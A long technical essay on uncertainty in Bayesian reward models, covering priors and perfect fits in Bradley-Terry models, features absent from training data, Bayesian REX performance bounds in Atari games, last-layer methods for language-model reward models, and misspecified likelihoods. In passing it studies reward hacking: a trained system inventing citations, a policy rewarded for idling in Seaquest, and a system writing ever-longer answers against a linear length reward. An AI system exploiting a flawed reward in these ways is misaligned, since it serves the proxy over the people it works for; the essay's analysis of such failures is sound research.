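An item that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score under maximum likelihood (*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, 2021). According to *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (2017), a flat prior on the scores gives a proper posterior under the same conditions that guarantee a finite maximum likelihood solution. Essentially, for any split of the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) attributes the infinite scores to the flat prior, which puts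 nearly all its weight on arbitrarily large scores. Its remedy is a prior equivalent to giving every item one invented win and one invented loss.

Reward models are especially prone to perfect fits because they have many parameters. A weighted sum of 512 features can reproduce any set of answers to 512 comparisons if the feature differences are linearly independent. Even if people answered 1,024 comparisons at random, the sum would typically have a 50% chance of being able to reproduce all their answers, by a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. In a ReLU network, a flat prior on all the weights fails even without a perfect fit. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so infinitely many settings of the weights, spread over an infinite volume, produce each function.

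Among proper priors, the shape of the tails matters as well as the width. Fitting a reward that is a weighted sum of features is logistic regression on feature differences, and statisticians call a perfect fit in logistic regression "separation". Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015) studied separation in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*. They simulated 30 observations that one predictor separated perfectly, and drew a million samples under each of three priors with the same centre and scale. The predictor's coefficient was smallest under the normal prior, larger under a Student-t prior with seven degrees of freedom and extremely large under the Cauchy prior, which has the heaviest tails.

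Under the Cauchy prior, the running average of that coefficient never converged. Ghosh and colleagues prove that its posterior mean does not exist, although the posterior is proper. The ergodic theorem guarantees convergence only for quantities whose posterior mean exists, so no sampler could have fixed the problem. In a second dataset, where the mean did exist, a better sampler mixed much faster but still produced unusually large coefficients. For a linear reward with Cauchy priors, the length coefficient would also have no posterior mean if the longer answer won every comparison, because length alone would then separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

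### Learning a utility from 20, 40 and 100 comparisons

Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, tested HMC on a problem of this kind, learning a decision-maker's utility from pairwise comparisons. They explain in an appendix why they rejected networks sampled by HMC.

The first simulation used a linear utility, x₁ + 2x₂, and a model with two weights, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The simulated decision-maker made no errors, and each weight had an independent standard normal prior. Only the ratio w₁/w₂, whose true value is 1/2, affects the ranking. Maximum likelihood came close to that ratio with 20 pairs. The ratio of the posterior mean weights also reached 1/2 quickly, but the ratios in individual draws did not match it closely. If every draw had the right ratio, the correlation between the weights would be 1. It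 was 0.75 after 20 pairs, 0.85 after 40 and about 0.95 after 100.

They then fitted a network to the one-dimensional function √x + 0.42 sin(2x), again with standard normal priors on all weights and biases. After 100 random comparisons, the fit was poor and the last-layer weights were nearly indistinguishable from draws from the prior. After 2,000 comparisons, the network fitted the function well and those weights had moved far from the prior.

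Wang and colleagues attribute both results to a conflict between scale invariance and independent priors. They argue that comparisons provide information about how the weights relate to each other, but the weights are independent under the prior, so it takes many comparisons to overcome the prior.

The linear case does not support the claim about independence. The density of two independent standard normal weights depends only on w₁² + w₂², so it is the same in every direction and doesn't favour any ratio over the true one. Part of the remaining uncertainty also comes from the limited data. If the pairs differ in random directions, 20 error-free answers narrow the true direction to an arc of about 17 degrees, on average. If the true direction is in the middle of that arc, every ratio between 0.32 and 0.70 fits all the answers.

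One can test the explanation by keeping the independent priors and replacing the likelihood with one that allows no errors. The last column shows the correlation this would give for an arc of average length centred on the truth.

| Comparisons | Correlation in the experiment | Same prior, likelihood without errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 100 | About 0.95 | 0.995 |

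With the same independent priors, 40 comparisons would be enough for a correlation of 0.97. Learning is more likely slow because the prior keeps the weights small. HMC needs a smooth likelihood, such as Bradley–Terry, which gives some probability to wrong choices, and more when rewards are small. If each weight had a prior standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the weights would be just as independent, but each comparison would provide up to about ten times as much information about their ratio. A larger β would have the same effect, because the predicted choices depend only on the product of β and the weights.

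Short runs may also have contributed. The researchers used 50 warm-up steps and 50 draws for ordinary optimisation problems in the same paper. An estimated correlation of 0.75 from 50 independent draws has a standard error of about 0.06, so runs of that length would make it hard to distinguish 0.75 from 0.85 but could not explain the rise to 0.95. A short run could matter much more for the network, because a chain that starts at weights typical of the prior may still be near them after 100 steps. The better result with 2,000 comparisons does not rule this out, because more data make the gradient steeper and move the chain away from its starting point faster.

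The last-layer weights are weaker evidence than they look, because a network can fit the data well while every weight looks like a draw from the prior. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) analyse a linear network with M hidden units that multiplies its input by a slope, which is the sum of M products of two weights. Even if the data determine the slope exactly, each weight has posterior mean 0 and almost its full prior variance, and the covariance between the two weights in each product is only the slope divided by M. They call this "prior conformity".

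However, prior conformity cannot explain the poor fit after 100 comparisons. Kobialka and colleagues also found that this conformity was strongest in the middle layers of deeper networks, while weights in the first and last layers often had distributions unlike the prior. The fit was probably poor because the likelihood contained too little information, and perhaps also because the chain had not run long enough.

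Scale invariance has a large effect on the reported uncertainty. Suppose error-free comparisons have fixed the direction of a two-weight vector exactly. The vector's length keeps its prior distribution, with mean 1.25 and standard deviation 0.66. If the features of two answers differ by one unit along that direction, in favor of the first, the reward gap has the same mean and standard deviation. The mean minus twice the standard deviation is therefore slightly below zero, even though the first answer is certainly better. With 512 weights, the prior alone fixes the length to within about 3%, so the posterior looks very precise about the size of the reward, although the comparisons carry no information about it.

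Wang and colleagues used an ensemble instead and rescaled each network's outputs before combining them. The rescaling removes most of the uncertainty about scale, which does not affect the ranking.

### Features that never varied in the data

The prior also determines what happens when a trained system produces answers unlike those people compared. If the reward is a weighted sum of 512 features, 100 comparisons can constrain at most 100 directions in weight space, and the posterior is the same as the prior in the other 412 or more.

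*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) showed how much damage this can do in neural networks. On the most heavily pixelated images, the 20-layer network from the 2021 reference run was 44% accurate with HMC and 69% accurate with ordinary training, even though HMC was more than five percentage points better on undistorted images.

They explain the result with the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value 0, so the weights attached to it are always multiplied by zero and never affect the likelihood. If the prior treats each weight independently, the posterior for those weights is the same as the prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes them to zero. If noise later turns a corner pixel grey, the pixel doesn't affect the trained network's output,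 but each network drawn from the posterior multiplies it by a random weight.

The same holds for any linear combination of inputs that is constant in the training data. If the weights and biases in the first layer have independent N(0, α²) priors, the combination of weights along that direction is still distributed as N(0, α²) in the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to MNIST images. Noise badly harmed the Bayesian average but barely affected the trained network when it was added along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. Along the 50 directions with the most variation, the two were about equally robust.

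These experiments used small networks and single chains of 100 iterations, but the result about unconstrained weights concerns the exact posterior, so more accurate sampling cannot remove the problem. Deep ensembles avoid it because ordinary training pushes their weights towards zero in the unconstrained directions.

In a linear reward, an unconstrained weight with mean 0 changes the reward's uncertainty but not its average. In a ReLU network, it can also change the average. If a unit's input is 0 and a random weight adds N(0, 1) to it, the unit's average output rises from 0 to about 0.4, because the ReLU sets negative values to 0. The outgoing weights, which the data may have constrained well, pass this change on to the reward.

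Extra uncertainty about an unfamiliar feature can be useful in a reward model. Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy, for which ignoring a grey corner pixel is clearly right. But suppose a trained system starts to invent citations, and none of the compared answers contained one. A reward model that ignores this feature will score such answers with unjustified confidence, while a posterior that keeps the prior spread will at least leave their rewards uncertain.

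The amount of uncertainty then depends entirely on the prior. For example, suppose an answer has an average reward of 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 from its familiar features, and a value of 1 for its new feature. If developers subtract twice the total standard deviation from the average and the new weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the answer scores 0.98 and ranks above the safe answer from the earlier example, which scores 0.8. If the prior standard deviation is 1, it scores −0.24 and ranks below the safe answer. The model fits all the comparisons equally well with either prior.

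### The case for simple Gaussian priors

Sommer and Rügamer defend the independent Gaussian prior on the weights against the criticism that it is a pointless default. They argue that it may usefully regularise a network that has many more weights than it needs, and that Bayesian networks with this prior have achieved state-of-the-art results in several recent papers. They add that ordinary training also starts from independent random weights and works well.

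Kobialka and colleagues support this defence theoretically. A Gaussian prior with equal variances respects many of the network's symmetries, and it keeps the posterior from spreading without limit in redundant directions, where the likelihood is flat. They also address the concern that large Bayesian networks ignore their data. In their samples, the distributions of individual weights resembled the prior, but the correlations between weights had a complicated structure that the prior lacks. Predictive scores levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains.

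These are good reasons to expect accurate predictions on data like the training data, but they do not show that the prior gives a sensible reward size or sensible uncertainty about new features. Kobialka and colleagues define flat directions by their effect on the network's outputs for the training inputs. Moving along some of these directions leaves the function unchanged everywhere, so a wide spread along them is harmless. Moving along others changes the function only on inputs absent from the training data, as with the weights attached to the corner pixels. In both cases the posterior over the weights looks like the prior, so we cannot tell the two kinds of direction apart from the weights alone.

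### Priors on functions and priors that learn their scale

Arnstad and colleagues describe two methods that instead start from the reward functions and work back to the weights. Tran and colleagues adjust the weight prior until the functions it produces resemble those of a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. Nalisnick and colleagues penalise networks whose predictions move far from those of a simpler model.

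For a reward model, the first method would let developers state their assumptions in terms of choices. They might say that the reward gap between two typical answers has a standard deviation of 2, so that for about 95% of pairs the better answer wins at most 98% of the time. People can discuss whether this is reasonable, which is hard to do for the variance of a weight in a middle layer. The assumption still determines how large the rewards are when the model fits the comparisons perfectly. Separately, a network can represent only some reward functions, whatever its prior.

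The prior that Arnstad and colleagues propose stays on the weights but lets the data influence their spread. The weight from input k to unit j has the distribution

N(0, τ²λ_j²ξ_jk),

where τ is a scale for the whole layer and λ_j a scale for all the weights entering unit j. The shares ξ_jk are positive and sum to one within each unit. They follow a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution for such shares, so if one weight receives more of the unit's variance, the others receive less. In their experiments, networks with this prior predicted competitively with far fewer effective parameters, and the advantage was greatest with correlated inputs and moderately small datasets. Preference data often have both properties.

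Heavy-tailed scales could bring back the problem that Ghosh and colleagues found with Cauchy priors. Arnstad and colleagues therefore cap the variance of each weight at a random limit whose distribution has lighter tails. For a linear reward with their settings, the prior means exist, and the posterior means also exist because the likelihood never exceeds 1. The size of the reward under perfect agreement still depends on the cap.

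Izmailov and colleagues instead propose giving the first-layer weights the prior N(0, αΣ + εI), where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs and ε is a small constant. This prior gives the weights almost no variance in directions where the inputs did not vary. It improved accuracy on distorted images considerably, though on some distortions the Bayesian average still did worse than ordinary training.

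These priors differ in how they treat a feature that was absent from all the comparisons. Under the usual Gaussian prior, the variance chosen by the modeller determines how much the feature could matter. Under the Dirichlet prior, the feature's weight shares scales with the weights of familiar features, so if those turn out to be small, its uncertainty shrinks too. The covariance prior assumes that the feature hardly matters, which suits a corner pixel but would make a reward model confident that invented citations hardly matter. The existing comparisons cannot show which assumption is right for that feature, so people have to compare answers in which it varies.

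## The network and its features: which rewards can be represented

Comparing answers that differ in a feature helps only if the reward model can respond to that feature. The set of functions that a model's weights can produce is called its hypothesis class. A reward function outside this class has probability zero under the prior and therefore under the posterior, however many comparisons people make and however long the chain runs.

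Even if the network and its features cannot represent the true reward, the credible intervals keep shrinking as data are added. The posterior concentrates on the representable reward that best predicts people's choices on average.

### A straight line fitted to a peak

Suppose answers come in five lengths, from 0 (very short) to 4 (very long), and people like medium answers best. The true rewards are 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0. People choose exactly as Bradley–Terry with β = 1 predicts, so the likelihood is correct. The reward model is a straight line, r(x) = wx, with a wide prior on the slope w. Developers have collected comparisons only among lengths 0 to 3, with all six pairs equally common.

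Let d be the difference in length within a pair and p the true probability that people pick the longer answer. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on w = 0.66, the slope at which d(p − σ(wd)) averages zero over the six pairs. Each comparison adds about 0.49 to the posterior's precision, so after n comparisons its standard deviation is about 1/√(0.49n). The table assumes that the observed choices match the true probabilities.

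| Comparisons | 95% interval for the slope | Implied probability that people prefer length 4 to length 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 to 0.94 | 68% to 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 to 0.75 | 76% to 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.63 to 0.69 | 78% to 80% |

The true probability is 1.8%. With 10,000 comparisons the interval is about a tenth as wide as with 100, but it is no closer to 1.8%. A system trained against this reward would write the longest answers it could, because the reward keeps rising in a straight line with length.

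The choice of comparisons determines which wrong reward the posterior concentrates on. If people had compared all five lengths equally often, the rise and the fall would cancel, and the posterior would concentrate on a slope of zero, as if length did not matter.

Adding a second feature, x², lets the model represent the true reward, 4x − x². With 100 comparisons among lengths 0 to 3, the 95% interval for the reward of length 4 minus that of length 2 is then about −6.1 to −1.9, which contains the true gap of −4. The straight-line model's interval, 0.8 to 1.9, is about a quarter as wide but excludes the true gap.

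MCMC can sample either posterior correctly, with R-hat close to 1. In this example, developers could discover the problem from the data, because the line predicts that 66% of people will prefer length 3 to length 2, and only 27% do. But the width of the interval would not prompt them to look.

A network with hidden layers can represent a peak, so the restriction is less severe when the chain varies every weight. But many methods sample only the last layer's weights. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features the earlier layers compute, and the posterior covers only such sums.

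### Bayesian Reward Extrapolation

Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX) was an early method of this kind. Brown and Niekum introduced it in a 2019 workshop paper, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, and *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* developed it the following year. It was designed to learn the goal of an Atari game from ranked demonstrations, without seeing the score. Earlier Bayesian methods had to train a new player for every reward the chain proposed, which took more than ten hours per sample on a graphics processor.

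Bayesian REX avoids this by using a Bradley–Terry likelihood over whole demonstrations and sampling very few weights:

1. Rank 12 demonstrations, which gives 66 pairs. In the experiments the rankings came from the true game scores, so they contained no human error.
2. Train a network that turns each game state s into a short list of features, φ(s).
3. Freeze that network and define the reward of a state as w·φ(s), the weighted sum of its features.
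4. Add up the features over each demonstration once, and store the 12 totals.
5. Run Metropolis–Hastings on the weights w alone.

With 64 features, scoring all the demonstrations for a new proposal takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications and doesn't require running the network again. A laptop could therefore produce 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

| | 2019 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
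| Weights sampled | 65 | 64 |
| Steps | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Normalisation of w | Absolute values sum to 1 | Squares sum to 1 |
| Standard deviation of proposals, per weight | 0.005 | 0.005 (0.05 for the game Seaquest) |
| Prior | Uniform | Uniform, but the worst demonstration must have a non-negative total reward |

The 2020 version set β to 1, discarded the first 5,000 steps and kept every 20th step after that. Normalising the weights fixes their overall size, which avoids the problem of perfect fits. The extra condition in the prior rules out half of all weight vectors before the chain uses any ranking. The paper describes this condition as a shift in the range of rewards, but a weighted sum has no separate constant to shift.

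Brown and Niekum plotted three randomly chosen weights for the game Breakout, and these appeared to mix rapidly. The plot is weak evidence about mixing in the later version, because the normalisation changed while the default proposal stayed the same. In the earlier version, the absolute values of the 65 weights sum to 1, so they average 0.015, and a typical proposal changes a weight by about a third of that. In the later version, the squares of the 64 weights sum to 1, so a typical weight is 0.125, and the same proposal changes it by 4%.

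If the 2020 chain accepted every proposal and the posterior covered the whole sphere of possible weights, its autocorrelation time would be about 2,500 steps, and the run would be equivalent to about 77 independent draws. A more concentrated posterior takes fewer steps to cross but causes more rejections, so the actual number of independent draws could be higher or lower.

### The uncertainty that the chain leaves out

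Sampling w measures uncertainty about how to weigh the features, while freezing the network treats the features themselves as known. For the reward gap between two answers, the total variance has two parts:

Var(gap) = E_φ[Var(gap | φ)] + Var_φ(E[gap | φ]).

The first part is the average variance within a set of features, and the second is the variance between the estimates from different sets. Last-layer sampling measures the variance for only one set, so it leaves out the second part. Suppose two sets are equally plausible, and the gap has a mean of 1.5 under one and 0.5 under the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3 under both. Last-layer sampling with either set gives a standard deviation of 0.3, but the total standard deviation is 0.58.

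The omission is most serious when the features lack something that people care about. If two answers have identical features, w·φ gives them the same reward for every w. The difference between their rewards is zero in every draw, so the posterior has no uncertainty about it.

In the example of sourcing and length, suppose the frozen features encode length but not sourcing. The posterior then has a single mode, the reward for length. The data support the reward for sourcing equally well, but that mode is missing because the features cannot represent it. A program that chooses questions by expected information gain would also never ask people to compare two answers that differ only in sourcing, because every posterior draw gives each answer a 0.5 probability of being preferred.

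### What the performance bounds caught and missed

The researchers used the samples mainly to put a lower bound on how well a policy (a way of playing the game) performs. They ran each policy 100 times, averaged its total features, and multiplied that average by each sampled w. This gave a distribution of total rewards, and they took its 5th percentile as a 95% lower bound. They also tested a policy that does nothing, since in some games a player can survive for a very long time without scoring.

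In Beam Rider this worked well. The idle policy had the highest expected reward, 102.5, but its lower bound was −1,557, far below the bound of 7.9 for the weakest real player. In Seaquest it failed:

| Seaquest policy | Game score | Steps survived | Expected reward | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest player | 339 | 1,078 | 24.3 | 10.8 |
| Strongest player | 888 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
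| Idle | 0 | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

Expected reward per step was 0.025 for both the strongest player and the idle policy, so the average reward function mostly rewarded survival. The posterior gave a 95% probability that the idle policy was worth at least 842.5, about 33 times the corresponding bound for the strongest player.

When the researchers added one ranked demonstration of idling and ran the chain again, the idle policy's expected reward fell to −322. The frozen features could therefore already distinguish idling from playing, since otherwise no extra ranking could have corrected the error. The failure occurred because the first posterior gave too little probability to weights that penalised idling.

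Survival time does not explain every error. One Beam Rider test compared policies over the same 2,000 steps. A policy trained on the learned reward scored 649 in the game, and one trained on the real score reached 2,135. Under the learned reward, however, the first policy's lower bound was 38.1, above the second policy's expected reward of 36.7. Optimising the learned reward produced a policy that was rated better with high confidence but scored less than a third as much. The test does not show whether the features or the weights caused the error.

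The paper states that the bounds are "only safe with respect to the assumptions", which it lists as good features, rapid mixing and accurate preferences. It leaves detecting a missing feature to future work.

### Changing the features

The researchers tested how much the features matter by training the network on the rankings alone, on four tasks that need no rankings, or on both. The four tasks were predicting the player's action, the next state and the time between two states, and reconstructing the screen. For each set of features, they sampled from the posterior and trained one policy on its average reward and another on its most probable reward. The table gives the higher of the two policies' average game scores.

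| Game | Rankings only | Other tasks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

The demonstrations and rankings were the same in every column. In Beam Rider, the score was 180 with one set of features and 5,870 with another, a much larger difference than the variation between games played by a single policy. Each chain ran on one set of features, so its intervals could not include this variation.

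Poor features can also make the bounds misleading. In the racing game Enduro, the 2019 version gave the lowest bound to the policy with the highest score. Brown and Niekum suspected that features trained only on the rankings had overfitted to them. With features trained on both kinds of task, the 2020 bounds ranked all seven tested Enduro policies correctly. The normalisation, the prior and the length of the run had also changed, so the features may not explain all of the improvement.

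### Architecture compared with the weight prior

The study behind the 2021 HMC reference run found that the choice of weight prior made much less difference. On the film reviews, the researchers ran one chain of 80 draws under each of three priors:

| Prior on the weights | Accuracy | Log-likelihood (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.866 | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two normals | 0.863 | −0.317 |
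| Logistic, with heavier tails | 0.869 | −0.304 |

They also tried different variances for the normal prior on the weights, using both the photographs and the reviews. A very small variance hurt performance, but a wide range of larger values worked well, and every value they tried beat ordinary training. They interpret these results as showing that the prior over functions, which they consider the one that matters, depends more on the network's architecture than on the distribution of its weights.

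This interpretation is plausible, but the experiments support only half of it directly, because they varied the prior and kept each architecture fixed. *RewardUQ* provides more direct evidence for reward models, because it varied the network used with the uncertainty method. Model size and initialisation had the largest effect on its measures of accuracy and calibration. *RewardUQ* suggests that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with a network already tuned for reward modelling.

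The results also don't justify ignoring the weight prior. The 2021 study measured predictions on held-out images and reviews. The researchers suggest that a wide prior makes each sampled network overconfident, while the average over networks can still be well calibrated. But averaging would not remove the prior's influence on the size of a reward when everyone agrees, or on the uncertainty about a feature that never varied, and held-out accuracy does not measure either influence.

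### The case for sampling part of a network

Sharma and colleagues make the best case for sampling only some of a network's weights. They dispute that making every weight random is the ideal and that anything less is a compromise. Sampling every weight would be the principled choice if it reproduced the posterior, but their analysis of the 2021 chains showed that it did not, even with 512 TPUs. A partly random network can still average over many functions that fit the data.

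They compared partly and fully random networks with four inference methods on eight datasets, and found no systematic benefit from making every weight random. With a Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10, a network with random weights only in its input and output layers slightly outperformed the fully random one, with 900 times fewer random weights. They also tested a larger network with variational inference:

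| Random part of the network | CIFAR-10 loss (lower is better) | CIFAR-100 loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.862 |
| Input layer | 0.187 | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 0.189 | 0.933 |
| Output layer and last block | 0.168 | 0.834 |
| All layers | 0.214 | 0.944 |

These results are good evidence for partial sampling in general, but weaker evidence for sampling only the output layer, the form most common in reward models. Randomness in the output layer alone did better than full randomness, but on CIFAR-100 it did clearly worse than no randomness. The best results came from also including the last block, which lets some of the features vary.

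Sharma and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide network with only n random biases before its last layer can approximate any continuous conditional distribution over n-dimensional outputs. Networks that are random only in the last layer generally cannot do this, because their outputs are limited to linear combinations of the random weights. Classification is an exception, since a network with fixed weights can output the probability of each class.

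A choice between two answers is a classification problem with two classes, so by this standard a network with no random weights could already be good enough, even though it represents no uncertainty about the reward. The theorem concerns what a network can predict, but a reward posterior also has to represent how much of the unpredictability comes from not knowing the reward. As in the earlier example of choosing questions, samples split evenly between 0.9 and 0.1 give the same average prediction as samples that all give 0.5, so a test on human choices would give both posteriors the same score.

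### Recent models with uncertainty in the last layer

Current reward models for language often follow the same plan as Bayesian REX, usually without MCMC. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) recommend two practical options, a deep ensemble and a Bayesian last layer. The Bayesian last layer gives a Gaussian distribution for each answer's reward after a single pass through the network. Some ensembles save computation in a similar way, by training several scoring layers on one shared, frozen network. Their members can therefore differ only in how they use the shared features.

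The Laplace method in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* estimates uncertainty only for the 512 or so weights of the scoring layer. In the paper's language-model experiment, training also adjusted about 6 million weights in the last two layers of the network, so the uncertainty estimate leaves out nearly all the weights that training changed.

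That estimate was still useful for choosing comparisons. With 1,400 comparisons, the best setting correctly predicted 59.7% of held-out choices, compared with 56.1% for standard training. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, from a single run. Another reward model was used in place of human annotators. These gains show that uncertainty about the scoring layer's weights helps select comparisons, but the method never measured uncertainty about the features, which could still be large.

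*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) adds a second source of randomness. Its reward is a sum of products θ_kΦ_k. All answers share the weights Φ, which represent uncertainty about the reward, while the factors θ are random for each answer and represent ambiguity in people's preferences. Variational inference fits both, and the language model that produces the distribution of θ is trained to a single best estimate of its parameters.

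This design also restricts the hypothesis class by requiring θ and Φ to be nonnegative, so a factor can raise the reward but never lower it. The reward can penalise invented citations only if the language model computes a factor that is high when they are absent. Duan and colleagues impose the restriction, together with priors that favour few active factors, to discourage the model from relying on superficial cues such as length. If that works, it improves the rewards, but the resulting uncertainty is still conditional on the restriction.

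*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a formula that shows the limit of last-layer methods. Let u be the difference between an answer's features and the average features of the answers it competes with. Under a Laplace approximation, the standard deviation of the answer's relative reward is √(uᵀH⁻¹u), where H measures how sharply the posterior curves around its peak. If u is zero, the standard deviation is also zero, regardless of the data and the prior.

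The same paper considers errors in the features. If the true feature difference lies within a distance δ of the computed one, and δ is smaller than the magnitude of the relative reward divided by the length of w, the sign of the relative reward cannot change. This result addresses the feature uncertainty that last-layer sampling omits, but it is a worst-case guarantee rather than a probability, and the developer has to decide how large δ might be.

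A large language model computes far richer features than 64 numbers learned from 12 games, so it is less likely to miss an important quality. It can still compute that quality in a form that a weighted sum cannot use, as with the preference for medium length. Hahami and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of the posterior variance from each reward, and note that this penalty is only as informative as the posterior. In the earlier example of invented citations, a wider prior on the citation feature was enough to rank the suspicious answer below the safe one. If the frozen features carry no information about invented citations, no prior on the last layer can have that effect.

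## The Bradley–Terry model and what it assumes about people

Suppose now that the network can represent any reward function, the prior is wide and the sampler is exact. The posterior still depends on the Bradley–Terry formula for how people choose. The examples below set β to 1, since its value raises separate problems. A modeller who uses this formula makes six assumptions about people and how they gave their answers:

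- Each answer has a single reward, the same for everyone. If one person wants short answers and another wants thorough ones, one score per answer has to serve both.
- The probability of a choice depends only on the difference in reward. A glaring error and an equally serious error buried in a footnote should then cost an essay the same number of votes.
- The curve that turns differences into probabilities is logistic. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% must prefer A to C. A normal curve gives 89%, so the two are hard to tell apart here. At five times the original gap, the logistic curve implies one wrong choice in 150 and the normal curve about one in 970.
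- Preferences contain no cycles. A majority cannot prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone and C to A for its brevity.
- Judgements are independent once the reward function is given. An annotator who copies a colleague violates this.
- For clips of behaviour, reward adds up over time. A clip with rewards of 3, 3 and 3 totals 9 and one with 5, 0 and 0 totals 5, so the model expects 98% of people to prefer the steady clip. Someone who judges a clip by its best moment prefers the other one.

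*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists preference cycles and differences between annotators as known violations of the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions. Bayesian REX assumes that reward adds up over time.

### Different populations, identical posteriors

Suppose 100 people each compare A with B once, and 75 choose A. They might be a divided population, in which 75 people always prefer A and 25 always prefer B. They might instead be 100 identical people who each choose A with probability 0.75. If g is the reward gap, the likelihood in both cases is

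σ(g)⁷⁵ σ(−g)²⁵.

With a wide prior, the posterior for g has a mean of about 1.10, a standard deviation of 0.23 and a 95% credible interval of 0.65 to 1.55. With the same random numbers, Metropolis–Hastings chains for the two populations would make the same moves, so R-hat and the effective sample size would also be the same.

The right decision can still differ. If the people are identical, the 25 votes for B are slips and everyone should get A. In the divided population, A reliably disappoints a quarter of the users. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B to each of the 75 people and 10 less than B to each of the other 25. On average, A is worth 1.75 less than B, but the posterior puts almost all its probability on A having the higher reward.

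Asking everyone a second time would distinguish the two cases. In the divided population everyone would repeat their answer, while only 62.5% of the identical people would. But this test requires developers to record who gave each label, and the standard likelihood has no term for the labeler's identity.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that anonymous two-way labels cannot identify such distinctions, so a better estimator cannot recover them. The paper also considers people who have no strict preference but must choose anyway. If 50 people prefer A and the other 50 choose at random because they cannot rank the two answers, about 75 of the 100 labels will again favour A. Letting people abstain would reveal this case.

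Comparing more pairs does not solve the problem. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, although everyone then puts A in the middle instead of B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying such hidden types requires rankings of at least three answers.

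When people disagree for reasons the data do not record, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, according to *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). An answer's Borda count is essentially how often it wins against the alternatives. Suppose 55 people rank three answers A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. A wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 72.5%. If all pairs are equally common, the fitted reward is higher for B, although a majority ranks A first. Without C in the dataset, A would have the higher reward.

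### Labels that repeat each other

Now suppose 100 people make independent judgements, 75 of them for A, but each judgement enters the dataset four times. This could happen if annotators copy each other. The likelihood is then σ(g)³⁰⁰ σ(−g)¹⁰⁰, the fourth power of the correct one. The peak stays at 1.10, but the precision is four times as high, so the reported standard deviation is 0.12 instead of 0.23.

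The 95% interval shrinks from 0.65–1.55 to 0.87–1.32. In repeated studies of this kind, intervals computed this way would contain the true gap only about 67% of the time. A longer chain would estimate the interval's endpoints more accurately but would not widen it.

Even weak correlation between an annotator's errors also makes the reported uncertainty too small. If each annotator gives k labels whose errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times the variance calculated by assuming independence. With 50 labels per annotator and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 3.45, so the correct standard deviation is almost twice the reported one.

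### The posterior under a wrong likelihood

In these examples the model is misspecified, meaning that no parameter setting reproduces the process that generated the data. Let θ* be the setting that maximises the average log-likelihood of a comparison under the true process. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on θ*. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves this for a Bradley–Terry model with unknown weights and temperature, without assuming that the model is correct. At θ*, the model's choice probabilities are as close as it can get to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average loss in log probability from using the model's distribution instead of the true one.

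Two quantities determine the spread:

V = −E[∇²ℓ(θ*)], the average curvature of the log-likelihood,

J = Var[∇ℓ(θ*)], the variance of its gradient from one comparison to the next.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that for a large number n of independent comparisons the posterior is approximately

N(θ̂, V⁻¹/n),

where θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate. But if developers repeatedly collected n new comparisons, their estimates would be distributed approximately as

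N(θ*, V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n).

Statisticians call V⁻¹JV⁻¹ the sandwich covariance. If the model is correct, J equals V, so the sandwich reduces to V⁻¹ and credible intervals have the right width. Otherwise J and V can differ. The posterior's width depends only on the curvature, V, while the estimate's actual variation also depends on how much the gradients vary, which J measures. Intervals are therefore too narrow when J is larger than V and too wide when J is smaller. With several parameters, they can be too narrow for one reward gap and too wide for another.

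Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate both errors with a normal model that assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is σ². Here V = 1 and J = σ². If σ is 2, a 95% credible interval contains the true mean about 67% of the time, and if σ is 0.5, it does so more than 99.9% of the time.

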